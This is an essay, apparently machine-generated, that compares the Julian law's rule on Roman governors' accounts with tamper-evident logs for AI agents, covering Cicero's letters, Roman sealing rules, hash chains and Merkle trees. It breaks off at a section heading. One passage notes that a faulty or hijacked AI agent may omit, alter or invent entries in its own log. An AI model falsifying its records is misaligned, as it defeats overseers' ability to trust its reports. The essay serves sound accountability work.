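# The Julian law on Roman governors' accounts as a precedent for tamper-evident logs of AI agents

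## Roman governors, AI agents and the problem of their records

Julius Caesar passed the Julian law on extortion (*lex Iulia de repetundis*) in 59 BC, when he was consul, one of the two annual heads of the Roman state. The law was meant to restrain the governors of Rome's provinces. Among other things, it required a governor to leave copies of his accounts in two cities of his province at the end of his term and file an identical copy at the treasury in Rome. Anyone who later suspected him of theft could then consult copies that he did not control.

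People who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, face a similar problem. The usual evidence of what an agent did is a log, which the agent's own software or the company running it usually writes. Several current proposals would make these logs tamper-evident, so that later changes leave a visible trace, and would give copies or proofs to outsiders. These proposals look much like Caesar's rule, but the comparison is only as useful as the details of both systems allow, starting with what a governor was.

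### The governor and the men who kept his books

The Latin *provincia* first meant an assignment, often a war, and only later a territory. Devereaux (2023), in *Collections*, describes the governor as a magistrate or former magistrate with *imperium*, the power of military command, which was close to absolute outside Rome. He led the garrison, heard disputes and capital cases, and arbitrated between the provincial towns and the *publicani*, private contractors who had bought the right to collect certain taxes. He also inspected the books, according to Livius' *Governor (Roman)*, which made him the province's auditor as well as the official whose own accounts matter here.

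He did all this with very few people. Devereaux estimates that the official staff numbered perhaps a dozen, and that the whole entourage, including slaves, freedmen and friends, was closer to 50 than to 500. Two of them handled the accounts.

The quaestor was a junior magistrate who managed the money, paying the army's costs out of what the province contributed and sending the remainder to Rome. He was assigned to the governor by lot rather than chosen by him, as the orator Cicero reminded his brother Quintus, then governing the province of Asia, in a letter of December 60 BC in *The Letters of Cicero, Volume 1*. In principle, the quaestor therefore began with no obligation to the governor, but he worked under the governor's command, and custom bound him to remain loyal to his old chief for life. His accounts could nevertheless serve as evidence, as World History Encyclopedia notes.

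The scribe ranked below the governor and the quaestor but was often the only one of the three with any training in accounts. *More on Public and Private Roman Accounting History* describes the quaestors' scribes as an organised corps of freeborn citizens, in three panels that served in annual rotation, while the quaestors were young politicians who soon moved on. Plutarch wrote that the treasury clerks' superiors knew so little that the clerks were in effect in charge. "The governor's accounts" is therefore shorthand for figures that a scribe wrote up and that both the quaestor and the governor had to answer for.

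Quaestors supervised the treasury (*aerarium*), which held public money and records in the temple of Saturn in Rome. Magistrates returning from the provinces were supposed to hand in their accounts there.

### The extortion laws

For a long time Rome hardly regulated its commanders. Drogula (2011), in *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors*, argues that early Romans would have thought regulation a mistake because wars changed quickly, messages travelled slowly, and the commander on the spot had to decide. That attitude changed as defeated enemies became subjects with complaints. In 171 BC the Romans appointed small panels of judges to recover property for communities in Spain. In 149 BC the Calpurnian law set up a permanent extortion court (*quaestio de repetundis*) to try officials for taking money unlawfully.

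Later laws changed it. A law of 123 or 122 BC, from the circle of the reformer Gaius Gracchus, doubled what a convicted man had to pay. It also moved the juries from senators to knights, wealthy citizens outside the Senate, because senators had refused to convict colleagues who were notoriously guilty. In 81 BC the dictator Sulla gave the juries back to the senators. *Los juicios de repetundis y su trasfondo político en época de Cicerón* (García Gérboles, 2025) recounts that he also cut the penalty to simple repayment. Caesar's law of 59 BC defined the offences more tightly, made more people liable and required the accounts in triplicate.

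The duty to file accounts in Rome was older than Caesar's law of 59 BC. *Repetundae*, an article in Smith's classical dictionary, lists people who failed to deliver their accounts to the treasury among those liable under Sulla's law. If that is right, Caesar's new requirement was to leave two copies in the province.

None of these laws let anyone try a governor while he governed. The statute of 123 or 122 BC, which survives in part on bronze, barred anyone from summoning a magistrate to court "as long as he holds a magistracy or the imperium" (translated in Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne 1961, *Acilian Law on the Right to Recovery of Property Officially Extorted*). The immunity suited a state that needed its generals in the field, but it also meant that any trial had to cover a year or more of events in a distant place, and that the accused had had his whole term to arrange the evidence.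 Trials were still not rare. García Gérboles counts 26 on record between 80 and 50 BC, a little under one a year.

### Verres and Cicero

Gaius Verres governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC. When his term ended, the Sicilians asked Cicero to prosecute him for extortion. Cicero had been a quaestor on the island a few years earlier and knew the province and its leading families.

Dickinson College Commentaries' *The Trial of Verres and Cicero's Speeches* recounts how a quaestor of Verres, Quintus Caecilius Niger, applied to bring the prosecution himself, no doubt at the prompting of the defence, and Cicero had to win a preliminary hearing to keep the case. In this instance, at least, the quaestor was not an independent check on the governor. The court gave Cicero 110 days to prepare, and he spent about sixty of them on a journey to Sicily to collect witnesses and documents. The trial opened on 5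 August 70 BC. The first hearing closed on 13 August, and Verres went into exile before the second could begin.

Cicero published the five speeches he had written for that second hearing anyway, and they are among the best surviving sources on how Roman officials kept and filed accounts. *More on Public and Private Roman Accounting History* quotes one in which he complains that Verres has still not handed in the accounts of his governorship, using the excuse that he is waiting for his quaestors. *The Trial of Gaius (or Caius) Verres* warns that what we know about Verres comes from Cicero, who was trying to ruin him. The speeches are therefore better evidence of how a prosecutor could attack a set of accounts than of what Verres took.

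Nearly twenty years later Cicero was himself governor of Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey. Wilkinson (1959) dates his year of office from August 51 to July 50 BC. Devereaux calls him a model governor by all accounts, who refused illegal bribes and still came home with 2.2 million sesterces, all of it lawful. Honest books from Cilicia would therefore have shown a governor growing rich, and a reader in Rome would have needed to know which gains the law allowed. Cicero also had to comply with Caesar's rule, and his letters about doing so are the main evidence for what it required.

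### Agents, harnesses and logs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling on tools and services, with little or no human direction at each step. The operator is the organisation that deploys and runs the agent. The harness is the software that runs the agent, relays its requests and usually writes its log, the running record of what the agent did. Suppose a small firm uses an agent to chase late payments. The agent requests a folder of invoices, and the harness opens the files and passes the text back. The agent finds three unpaid invoices, writes three emails and requests that they be sent, and the harness hands them to the mail service.

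A month later, a customer complains that he received someone else's invoice. Nobody at the firm watched the emails go out, so an employee opens the log.

What a firm can learn from an agent's log depends on what the harness recorded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what to record when one agent hands work to another: who made the request, what the task was, which authorisation the caller used, the time, and the outcome. Its sample format marks each outcome as completed, failed or rejected. Such an entry would show the firm that an email went out at 14:02 with the proper permission, but not which invoice was attached.

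In this example the firm both operates the agent and wants the truth, but often these are different parties. A customer may rely on an agent that runs on another company's machines, and then the customer learns of events through that company as well as through the agent. From here on, "the supervised party" means whoever's conduct the record is meant to expose, which is the governor in the Roman case and the agent together with whoever runs it in the modern one.

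### Judging a delegate from its own records

Roman governors and AI agents are both given wide powers and act out of sight. Those who judge them afterwards depend on records that the governors or agents helped to make.

Romans knew that a governor could remove damaging records from his own files. One letter in *Cicero's Letters to and from his brother Quintus, Book 1* dates from 26 October 59 BC, the year of Caesar's law, when Quintus was preparing to leave Asia. Governors issued official letters granting people supplies, payments or favourable decisions, and Quintus had signed some carelessly. Cicero told him to have the damaging ones destroyed before he left, starting with the unfair ones, then those that contradicted others, then the oddly worded and the insulting. He added "if you can", a justified caveat because Quintus could do nothing about letters that other people held. Volumes of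 selected letters already existed and drew hostile comment, and one man was showing people a letter in which Quintus had talked of burning a father and son alive.

Cicero, who had prosecuted Verres, gave this advice to his brother Quintus, whose honesty he praised in the same correspondence. Even an honest governor could want a tidier record.

Figuera (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI agents in *Notarized Agents*. Commercial monitoring products collect their data from the agent's own process or from the operator's systems. An agent that is faulty, or that an attacker has taken over, may therefore omit, alter or invent entries in its own record. An operator with something to hide can also rewrite the log before the customer sees it. The faulty agent has no good Roman counterpart, because a governor who left something out of his accounts generally knew that he had, whereas a log can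 be wrong without anyone intending it.

According to *Right to History* (2026), by Jing Zhang, people need such a record to know what happened, to prove it to third parties, and to check that the agent stayed within its permissions. Zhang complains that researchers and companies have built many tools for limiting agents but very few for producing evidence afterwards. Lawyers have started to worry especially about proof for third parties. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, has built a course of 21 debatable propositions around whether an agent's logs can establish what happened once a dispute reaches litigation or an audit.

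### Ancient precedents in current writing

Writers on AI agents already draw on antiquity, mostly to decide who pays for damage. Roman law let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, and the master's liability could be limited to the fund's value. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests a "digital peculium", meaning capital or insurance required to cover harm an agent causes. *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, a Digital Bytes newsletter piece, adds that the more authority a principal grants an agent, the more the principal should stand to lose. Other writers use the common law of agency, which covers people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it as a way of thinking about the problem, but reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents in the legal sense. These works all deal with responsibility and assume that someone can find out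 what the agent did.

Figuera comes closer to the question of records. He cites Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BC, clay tablets on which named witnesses pressed their own seals, and says that Roman notaries inherited the practice. He gives this only a few sentences and examines no particular case. The precedent also supports a different arrangement from Caesar's rule. Figuera's witnesses were present at the event and independent of the person whose act they recorded, and he wants the services that an agent calls to serve as such witnesses. Under Caesar's rule, the governor's own side produced the accounts, and outsiders received them only when they were finished.

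Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the Julian law and the logs of AI agents. The comparison is made here, and it has had no critics yet to find its weak points, so it is worth setting out the argument in a form that can fail one piece at a time. Two terms come first. A seal is any device, from the impression of a signet ring to a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, that shows whether a record has changed since someone applied it. A custodian is a party other than the supervised party that holds a copy of the record, or a fingerprint of it. The argument from precedent then runs:

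1. Sealing a record exposes any later change to it.
2. Keeping several copies defeats both loss and the substitution of a false version.
3. The outside custodians are independent of the supervised party.
4. The record is true and complete when the supervised party deposits it.
5. Somebody compares the copies with each other and with other evidence, and acts on the result.

If all five hold, people far from the events can learn from the deposited record what the supervised party did and call it to account.

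Caesar's rule supports some of the five premises better than others. It plainly provides for copies and for custodians outside the governor's staff. The texts that describe the deposited accounts do not mention seals, so Roman evidence for the first premise has to come from elsewhere. The fifth premise depends on people having a reason to look at the records.

Unlike the others, the fourth premise concerns completeness, which means that everything that should have gone into the record did. Seals, copies and custodians protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed the entries since they were recorded. Whether the record is complete is settled before any custodian receives it. A governor who left a bribe out of his books could deposit three identical copies, have all of them survive unchanged, and fully comply with the rule on copies.

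## What the Julian law required of a governor's accounts

The wording of Caesar's clause on accounts has not survived. Our knowledge of it comes from letters Cicero wrote as he prepared to leave Cilicia in the summer of 50 BC, and above all from one he wrote the following January to Lucius Mescinius Rufus, his former quaestor there (*Ad Familiares* 5.20). Rufus had complained about several entries in the accounts of the governorship, and about Cicero's filing them in Rome without waiting for him. Rufus's letter is lost, so we have to work out each complaint from Cicero's reply.

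Cicero, a professional advocate, is defending himself in the reply. That matters little for his description of the rules, because Rufus had worked under the same law and would have noticed a false one. There is more reason to doubt Cicero's account of how he treated Rufus, whom he claims to have trusted almost more than himself. In June 50 BC, when he had to leave someone in charge of the province, he had told his friend Atticus that nobody could be less suitable than Rufus (*Cicero’s Letters to Atticus, Book 6*). Cotton (1979) notes that historians disagree about how the two men got on in Cilicia, and that other letters of 49 and 46 BC suggest a renewed or new friendship.

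### Two cities and the treasury

Cicero writes that the Julian law required him to leave accounts in the province and file the same accounts at the treasury *totidem verbis*, literally "in just as many words". This central rule covered the text as well as the totals. A governor who obeyed it could not leave a full account in the province and file a summary in Rome, or describe a payment differently in the two copies.

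A few lines later Cicero says that he deposited the accounts in two cities, Laodicea and Apamea, which he regarded as the two chief ones, "for it had to be the chief cities". The Latin adjective, *maximae*, could also mean "largest". Both cities lay in Phrygia, at the western end of a province that then stretched well beyond Cilicia proper. Cicero cites only his own judgment that they were the chief cities, so the governor apparently made the choice himself, within whatever limit the adjective set. He passed over Tarsus, from which he wrote several letters that summer.

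Those letters, written before the quarrel, confirm the rule. In one, Cicero told Atticus that he had ordered Mescinius to wait for him at Laodicea, so that he could leave completed accounts in two cities as the Julian law required. Another, dated 18 July and now in *Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 2*, went to Gnaeus Sallustius, the acting quaestor in neighbouring Syria. With permission from his governor, Marcus Bibulus, Sallustius had decided not to deliver copies of his accounts. Cicero doubted that the law allowed this and told Sallustius that he, at least, ought to obey it. Cicero evidently thought the rule bound a quaestor as well as a governor.

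It is harder to tell whether the two men's accounts formed a single document. In July 50 BC Cicero told Sallustius that he was thinking of depositing his quaestor's accounts at Apamea, and in January 49 BC he called the deposited accounts his own. Yet Rufus still had his own return to make that January. Cicero agreed that Rufus must enter a certain transaction in it and assured him that their balances would still match. Perhaps the staff drew up one set of figures in the province and each man then answered for them separately in Rome, but Cicero never explains the arrangement.

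Filing accounts in Rome also began a thirty-day period in which a returning governor could submit the names of officers and staff whom he recommended for rewards. Even Cicero, a former consul with a leading lawyer among his close friends, had supposed that he could do this whenever he liked, and he found out about the limit afterwards. He had submitted the names of the military tribunes, the prefects and his own young companions, but apparently not Rufus's, and he apologises for the result. He does not say which law set the limit.

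### Which Julian law

Cicero writes only "the Julian law", both to Rufus and in the two letters of 50 BC, without specifying which of the several laws Caesar passed as consul he means. A date of 59 BC is reasonably safe. Bibulus, Caesar's fellow consul that year, had tried to block his legislation by announcing bad omens and afterwards treated the year's laws as void. Evelyn Shuckburgh, who translated the letters, gives this as the reason Bibulus ignored the rule on accounts, and his refusal makes sense only if the rule belonged to one of those laws.

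Assigning it to Caesar's extortion law in particular is an inference, though a good one. Sulla's extortion law had apparently included the duty to file accounts in Rome, but *Repetundae, or Pecuniae Repetundae* cites no ancient source for this. The same article describes Caesar's law as a statute of many chapters that took over some provisions from earlier laws, and this duty could easily have been one of them.

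The extortion law regulated more than the taking of money. *La lex Iulia de pecuniis repetundis nell'interpretazione dei giuristi del principato* (Pietrini, 2023) cites bans on senators fitting out ships for trade and on a governor sending his deputy home before leaving the province himself. A rule about the accounts a governor must leave behind would fit naturally with the second ban. Morrell's book, reviewed in BMCR (2019), discusses the law among the important decisions on provincial administration in the fifties BC.

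We cannot tell from the statute itself whether it included a clause on accounts. Pietrini explains that we know its contents mainly through jurists of the second and third centuries AD, who described it after courts and lawyers had long reinterpreted it. The sixth-century compilers who preserved extracts from those jurists put the passages on unlawful gain under the heading of extortion and at least two of the administrative bans elsewhere. A clause on accounts could have been lost in this process. Even if the law did include one, its force is uncertain, because modern scholars disagree about whether the extortion court could convict a man who broke an administrative ban without profiting from it.

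### What changed in 59 BC

Cicero tells Rufus that before Caesar's law he would have done this work just outside Rome. The governor and his quaestor would travel home, go through the accounts together and then hand them in. He assures Rufus that under "the old rule and ancient custom" he would never have filed without him, given the close tie between their offices. The new law required the accounts to be ready before the governor left, so he had to do that work in the province.

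Twenty-one years earlier Cicero had argued nearly the opposite. *More on Public and Private Roman Accounting History* quotes his complaint about Verres's missing accounts, in which he cites a senate decree that made them due as soon as Verres left office and mocks the idea that a governor could not file without his quaestor. Cicero was attacking an enemy in that speech and soothing a colleague in the letter, so neither passage neutrally states the old rules. Most likely, joint settlement was a courtesy between colleagues that a governor in trouble could also use as an excuse for delay.

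Caesar's rule left less room for that excuse and kept governors from using the journey home to adjust their figures. Cicero's year of office ended in July 50 BC and by mid-October he had only reached Athens, so under the old custom he and Rufus would have had months to reconsider their entries, far from anyone in the province who could contradict them. We don't know from the letters whether Caesar had this in mind. Either way, the rule was awkward for an honest governor, who had to finish his accounts during his last weeks in office while handing over an army and a province.

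### Who wrote them

Cicero's scribe, Marcus Tullius (not Tiro, his better-known private secretary), did the clerical work. Cicero writes that he put Tullius entirely at Rufus's disposal. Rufus then brought in Marcus Mindius, a banker whom Cicero calls Rufus's brother. Cotton notes that the Latin word can also mean a cousin, which would explain the different family name. Together they drew up the accounts while Cicero was away, and Cicero insists that he only read them. When his scribe gave him the finished book, he treated it as coming from Rufus's brother as well.

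The absence is easy to believe, since Cicero was in Tarsus for part of that summer and had told Rufus to wait in Laodicea. But further on he describes his own part differently. Rufus had apparently suggested that the scribe was behind one of the entries. Cicero is offended, and asks in effect whether Rufus thinks he let a clerk write whatever the man liked in so important and dangerous a duty, without even having it read aloud to him. He says the arrangement was his own idea and that he had worked it out with some care.

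The two statements are compatible, since a governor can decide how to treat a difficult debt and leave his staff to write up everything else. Still, each one suits the complaint it answers. When Rufus accused him of imposing his own version of the accounts, Cicero said he had only read them, but when Rufus credited someone else with an entry, Cicero said he had designed it. Anyone who consulted the finished accounts in Laodicea could not have told which man had decided what. Cicero also mentions no one from outside the two officials' circle taking part, so the whole document came from the people being supervised.

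### The Valerius debt

The entry that Cicero was proud of concerned a debt to the state that a contractor named Valerius had incurred and sureties had guaranteed. Shuckburgh guesses that a man named Volusius had bid too much for a public contract and that Valerius, a banker, had given security for him, but he admits that we cannot tell. Rufus put the sum at 3 million sesterces, and Cicero corrected it to 1.9 million. Lawyers had advised Cicero that the debt could not pass from Valerius to Volusius and that Valerius's sureties were liable for it.

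This was bad for people close to Cicero. He rescued several of them, including one of his own deputies and his prefect, Quintus Lepta. Some money had already come in under Valerius's name, and Cicero writes that he entered the balance in the accounts. Shuckburgh takes this to mean that Cicero satisfied himself that the treasury would lose nothing, then marked the rest of the debt as remitted on his authority as governor. Cicero defends the decision by arguing that, so long as the Roman people got what belonged to them, a good man should consider the interests of so many friends and fellow citizens. He adds that everyone praised the plan except his scribe, who did not much like it.

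Cicero was answerable for the accounts, and he chose to record a debt to the state in a way that spared members of his own staff a heavy loss. This does not prove he was dishonest, as he took legal advice and explained himself openly to Rufus. But the word-for-word rule gave no protection against such a choice. We know about the scribe's doubts only because Cicero mentioned them in a private letter to Rufus, which he said Rufus could tear up.

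Another of Rufus's complaints concerned an omission. He had placed public money in a temple on Cicero's orders, but the accounts did not mention the orders. Cicero replies that he thought a note unnecessary because other documents made the facts perfectly clear. They named Publius Sestius as the recipient and identified the senate's decree and the written instructions from Cicero and Rufus under which he got the money. Cicero now wishes he had included the note, and he invites Rufus to put the transaction in his own return with the words "on my authority". By Cicero's account, the missing information existed elsewhere, but a reader who had only the deposited copies would not have known to look for it.

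### What a governor could still correct

The last item in the letter is an error of 100,000 sesterces. Rufus had written earlier from Myrina, acknowledging that the mistake was his. Cicero replies that if there was a mistake, Mindius and Tullius were to blame, and that in any case nobody could correct it, "for I had already deposited my accounts and quitted my province". Rufus stood to lose the money and seems to have hoped that Cicero would make it good. Cicero answers, half in jest, that he has none to give, because he had left his lawful gains with tax contractors at Ephesus and Pompey had since taken them all. He tells Rufus to bear his much smaller loss calmly.

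Cicero does not mention any law against corrections. He gives two facts, that he had deposited the accounts and that he had left. In a note to Cicero's letter, Shuckburgh supplies a reason why they might have been enough. Nobody could alter the copies in the two cities, and the treasury's copy had to match them word for word. Once the first two had left the governor's hands, the third could not differ from them, and the law needed no separate ban on changes. This fits Cicero's answer to Rufus's general complaint. He would have waited for Rufus before filing in Rome, he writes, had he not considered accounts left in the province as good as filed. (A gap in the text follows, so he may have explained further.)

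The obstacle may also have been partly practical. Correcting the accounts would have meant sending someone back to two inland cities after the governor had sailed and persuading both to accept a new text. Cicero's wording is consistent with either explanation.

Another passage makes the rule look less absolute. Cicero says that the accounts recorded an item of 900,000 sesterces as Rufus or his brother had wanted. He adds that if he can still correct anything, he will have to consider what the laws allow, since he has not made use of the senate's decree. Shuckburgh supposes that the senate had granted Cicero extra time to submit his accounts, and that by filing early he had given up everything except the ordinary legal allowance for corrections. Cicero's sentence about corrections also contains the phrase *de logaeo*, which Shuckburgh takes to refer to the posting of the public ledger, though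 he calls both its reading and its meaning very uncertain.

Taken at face value, this means a governor might have had some lawful way to correct his accounts after filing them, which is hard to reconcile with the flat refusal over the 100,000 sesterces. Perhaps the treasury accepted a separate note of correction that left the deposited text unchanged, or perhaps Cicero was politely offering to look into something he expected to prove impossible. The surviving text does not show which. Cicero treated deposit as final when a colleague asked him for money, but we cannot conclude from this that the law forbade every later change.

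Making the accounts final had a drawback even on the stricter reading. Rufus, who had supervised the drafting, believed that they contained an error of 100,000 sesterces, but the rule meant to keep them honest also prevented anyone from correcting it.

### Made up and compared

Cicero describes what he deposited as *rationes confectas collatas*. *Rationes* means accounts, and *confectas* means made up or completed. *Collatas* is the difficult word, from a verb that means to bring together or compare. The letter mentions no outside auditor, although Shuckburgh's translation of the last two words as "made up and audited" suggests one to a modern reader.

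Cicero's own usage is a better guide. A few lines earlier, he uses the same two verbs to say that under the old custom he and Rufus would have compared the accounts and completed them together. So *collatas* probably refers to a comparison between the governor's side and the quaestor's. That would also suit his argument, because Rufus was complaining that Cicero had left him out.

*Collatas* could also mean that the clerks compared the copies with one another, which would have been sensible because the law required identical texts, or that they balanced receipts against payments. Cicero used only *confectas* when he described the same duty to Atticus, which is a slight reason to think that *collatas* was his own word and not the statute's. On any of these readings, the people who did the comparing belonged to the staff whose conduct the accounts recorded.

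### The missing seals

Cicero does not mention a seal anywhere in the letter to Rufus. He writes of leaving, depositing and filing accounts, but never of closing or stamping them. He does not mention seals in connection with the accounts when he writes to Atticus or Sallustius either. The closest he comes is telling Rufus that the facts about the temple money were "imprinted" with many traces. The metaphor is of footprints rather than signet rings, and it concerns the other documents that recorded the payment, not the accounts in the two cities.

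The copies may have been sealed even though Cicero doesn't mention it. Rufus had supervised the work himself and was quarrelling about entries, so Cicero had no reason to tell him how the book was fastened. Seals were also part of ordinary life. In *Cicero's Letters to Atticus, Book 6*, Cicero mentions looking at a letter before breaking its seal, and he tells of a man who found some embarrassing luggage while sealing up the goods of someone who had just died. A clerk in Laodicea might well have sealed a governor's accounts out of habit.

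Such a habit would still be a guess, and it would not show that the Julian law required seals. It would also raise the question of what the provincial copies were for, since people can readily consult an open copy but must break the seal to read a closed one. Cicero does not say whether the two cities held open or sealed copies, or whether anyone there ever asked to see them. The surviving Roman rule on sealing from extortion cases applied to documents that a prosecutor had gathered for a trial.

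## What a seal proves

That rule comes from a speech Cicero gave in 59 BC, the year of Caesar's law, in defence of Lucius Valerius Flaccus. Flaccus had governed Asia, and Decimus Laelius was prosecuting him for extortion, partly on the strength of documents from cities in the province. In the English text on Perseus, Cicero reminds the court that the law required the prosecutor to bring such documents to the praetor, the magistrate in charge, within three days. The judges, who served as the jury, sealed them, and the documents then stayed in a public office so that nobody could easily tamper with them. Laelius had taken some thirty days, and Cicero objected that his documents "are sealed up after they have been tampered with."

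An unbroken seal shows that nobody has changed the text since it was sealed, but not what happened to it before. Cicero could therefore accept that every seal on Laelius's documents was genuine and unbroken, and still tell the judges that the contents were false.

The delay gave Laelius's side an opportunity to tamper with the documents, but it does not prove that they did. Cicero was defence counsel, and in this passage he identifies no altered entry and no witness to an alteration. He also attacked the documents by having letters read out to show that Greek cities habitually entered whatever suited them in their accounts. According to *The First Triumvirate at Home and Abroad in Cicero's Pro Flacco* (2018), his fellow advocate Hortensius probably dealt more with the facts of the case and left Cicero the final emotional appeal. Cicero's statement of the rule deserves more trust than his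 accusation, because the praetor and the prosecutor both knew the law.

### Which law, and whose documents

Cicero refers to the statute containing the sealing rule only as "the law". Greenidge (1901), in *The Legal Procedure of Cicero's Time*, places the trial of Flaccus under the Julian law, but only in passing, while discussing adjournments. The dates fit, since modern scholars put the trial between August and November of 59 BC, the year of Caesar's law. But Flaccus had left Asia before Caesar became consul, and Laelius may have started collecting evidence before the new law passed, so Cicero may mean Sulla's extortion law instead. The sealing rule could also have been in both laws.

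If Greenidge is right, the same statute probably required governors to deposit their accounts and prosecutors to have their documents sealed. Even then, we could not assume that the governors' accounts were sealed too, because the two rules guarded against different people. The governor was the suspect when he drew up his accounts, but the prosecutor had the motive and the chance to change a city's books once he had collected them. Cicero complains that Laelius's side had kept the public documents in its own hands.

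Greenidge reconstructs the whole procedure, mostly from Cicero's prosecution of Verres. A prosecutor could demand documents and search a house if the owner refused. He immediately sealed what he found, doubtless before witnesses, to avoid suspicion of forgery. Cicero had the temple accounts at Syracuse closed with the city's public seal before he took them away. On Greenidge's reading, the three days ran from the end of the period allowed for collecting evidence. The judges then added their seals, and at the trial they passed the original documents around.

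The documents received two sets of seals, and only the prosecutor's, which were applied first, protected them on the journey. We don't know whether Laelius sealed his documents in Asia. If he did, and the court found those seals intact, the thirty days would matter much less than Cicero suggested.

### Signets, clay and thread

Romans usually sealed a document by tying it shut and pressing a signet ring into wax or clay over the thread. They often wrote on wax-coated wooden tablets, which a writer could smooth over and use again. A careless erasure might show, as it did in a tax company's books that Cicero inspected in Sicily. The sealed thread made it hard to reach the writing inside without leaving a trace.

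Forgers evidently found ways round this. Suetonius, in his life of the emperor Nero, who ruled more than a century after Flaccus's trial, reports a new rule against forgery that required people to bore holes through the tablets and pass the thread through three times before sealing. A thread wound round the outside could presumably be slipped off and put back. Suetonius adds that witnesses to a will were to see the first two tablets with only the testator's name on them, so they could seal the will without learning who inherited.

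A sealed document is hard to consult, which is one reason to doubt that Cicero's deposited accounts were sealed. Many surviving Roman tablets avoid this problem by carrying the text twice, once inside under seal and once on the outside where anyone can read it. Readers broke the seal only if they disputed the outer text.

A seal also identified the person or city that had applied it, but Flaccus's trial shows how little this could prove about the contents. Asclepiades, an envoy from the Phrygian town of Acmonia, had given evidence damaging to Flaccus, and the defence produced a testimonial in Flaccus's favour from the same town. In Cicero's telling, again on Perseus, Asclepiades looked at the public seal and accepted it, but dismissed the contents because, he said, his fellow citizens sealed whatever the moment required.

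Cicero then turned to the material of the seals. The testimonial bore "Asiatic chalk", a clay that people in the province used on both public and private letters. The prosecution's document from Acmonia had a wax seal. Cicero hinted that someone had forged it in Rome, though he admitted that it might have come from Acmonia. The wax was only a reason to doubt where the document had been sealed.

Greenidge draws the same distinction for witnesses who sealed written evidence. A witness who sealed a copy of an account book could vouch that it matched the original, but one who sealed another man's statement could often vouch only that the man had made it. Greenidge rejects the Roman teacher Quintilian's remark that such seals took the place of the oath a witness swore in court, because an oath concerned the truth of a statement, which the sealers often could not know. Verres had taken advantage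 of this when he had his friends seal answers that his ship captains had been instructed to give.

### A chain of five entries

The digital equivalent of a seal is a hash, a short fingerprint of a text. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing a single letter gives a completely different result. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Someone who recorded a file's hash last month can therefore check whether the file has changed since.

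A log grows all the time, so one fingerprint of the whole file would soon be out of date. A hash chain solves this by computing each entry's fingerprint from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the entry *e*ᵢ and the previous fingerprint *h*ᵢ₋₁ end to end. The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every entry so far.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published a scheme of this kind in 1991, for proving when a digital document existed. They worried that a service that dated documents might be persuaded to backdate one, so they linked each certificate to the one before. Nobody could then insert a document into last year's sequence without changing every certificate issued since.

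A toy version shows how the chain works. Suppose the payment-chasing agent from earlier has emailed five invoices, numbered 12, 40, 25, 60 and 31. Each fingerprint is the last two digits of 3 times the previous fingerprint plus the invoice number, starting from 0. The second entry's fingerprint is 3 × 12 + 40 = 76. Later, someone at the firm changes entry 3 from 25 to 24 to hide that invoice 25 went out.

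| Entry | Invoice | Original fingerprint | Invoice after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 | 40 | 76 |
| 3 | 25 | 53 | 24 | 52 |
| 4 | 60 | 19 | 60 | 16 |
| 5 | 31 | 88 | 31 | 79 |

If he changes only the invoice number, anyone who repeats the sum for entry 3 gets 52, while the log still has 53. If he also changes that fingerprint to 52, entry 4 no longer fits, because its sum now gives 16 instead of 19. But if he then replaces 19 with 16 and 88 with 79, a newcomer who receives only the altered log can check every entry and will find nothing wrong.

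Suppose a customer wrote down the last fingerprint, 88, on the day of the fifth email. That number is a checkpoint. If the firm later hands over a log that ends in 79, the customer knows that someone has changed something in the first five entries. He doesn't know which entry or why, but the firm can't explain away the mismatch.

(With only a hundred possible fingerprints, the toy is easy to cheat. By also changing the last invoice from 31 to 40, the forger gets back to 88. The security of a real chain rests on nobody being able to find such a compensating change.)

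A digitally signed log still needs the checkpoint. The signer uses a secret key to sign the log's fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Like a signet ring, the secret key stops an outsider from passing off his own log as the firm's. But anyone who holds that key, including the firm, can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) illustrates this point with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm gives an auditor a chained and signed log that passes every check. The auditor still cannot rule out that the firm rewrote the whole chain, because nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint. Zhao also advises buyers to be wary of vendors who call their logs "tamper-proof". No arrangement of hashes prevents a change, and a chain and a checkpoint can at most expose one.

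### Proving one entry out of a million

To check a chain, the customer has to go through every entry since his last checkpoint, which is slow for a long log and may show him a lot of other people's business. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by arranging the hashes differently.

The keeper of the log hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. He repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, is left at the top. The root can serve as the checkpoint, since a change to any entry changes every hash above it.

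Suppose a log has four entries, and the customer, who holds the root, wants to know whether entry 3 belongs to it. The keeper gives him the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The customer hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the joint hash, and compares the final result with the root. He doesn't need to see the other three entries.

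Doubling the log adds one layer to the tree and therefore one hash to the proof. A proof for one entry needs three hashes in a log of eight entries and four in a log of sixteen. A log of a million entries is close to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so a proof for one of them needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes total 640 bytes. If each entry took 512 bytes, the full log would be about half a gigabyte.

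Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used trees of this kind for tamper-evident logs in 2009. Their design also gave short proofs that a newer version of a log still contained an older one unchanged. A customer who has last week's checkpoint and today's can therefore ask for proof that the firm has only added entries since last week, and doesn't need to download either version of the log.

Like the witnesses to a Roman will, someone who keeps a root or the end of a chain doesn't need to read the log it covers. But if the log is lost, its 32-byte fingerprint proves only that some log existed, and nobody can reconstruct the entries from it.

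### A recorder for agents

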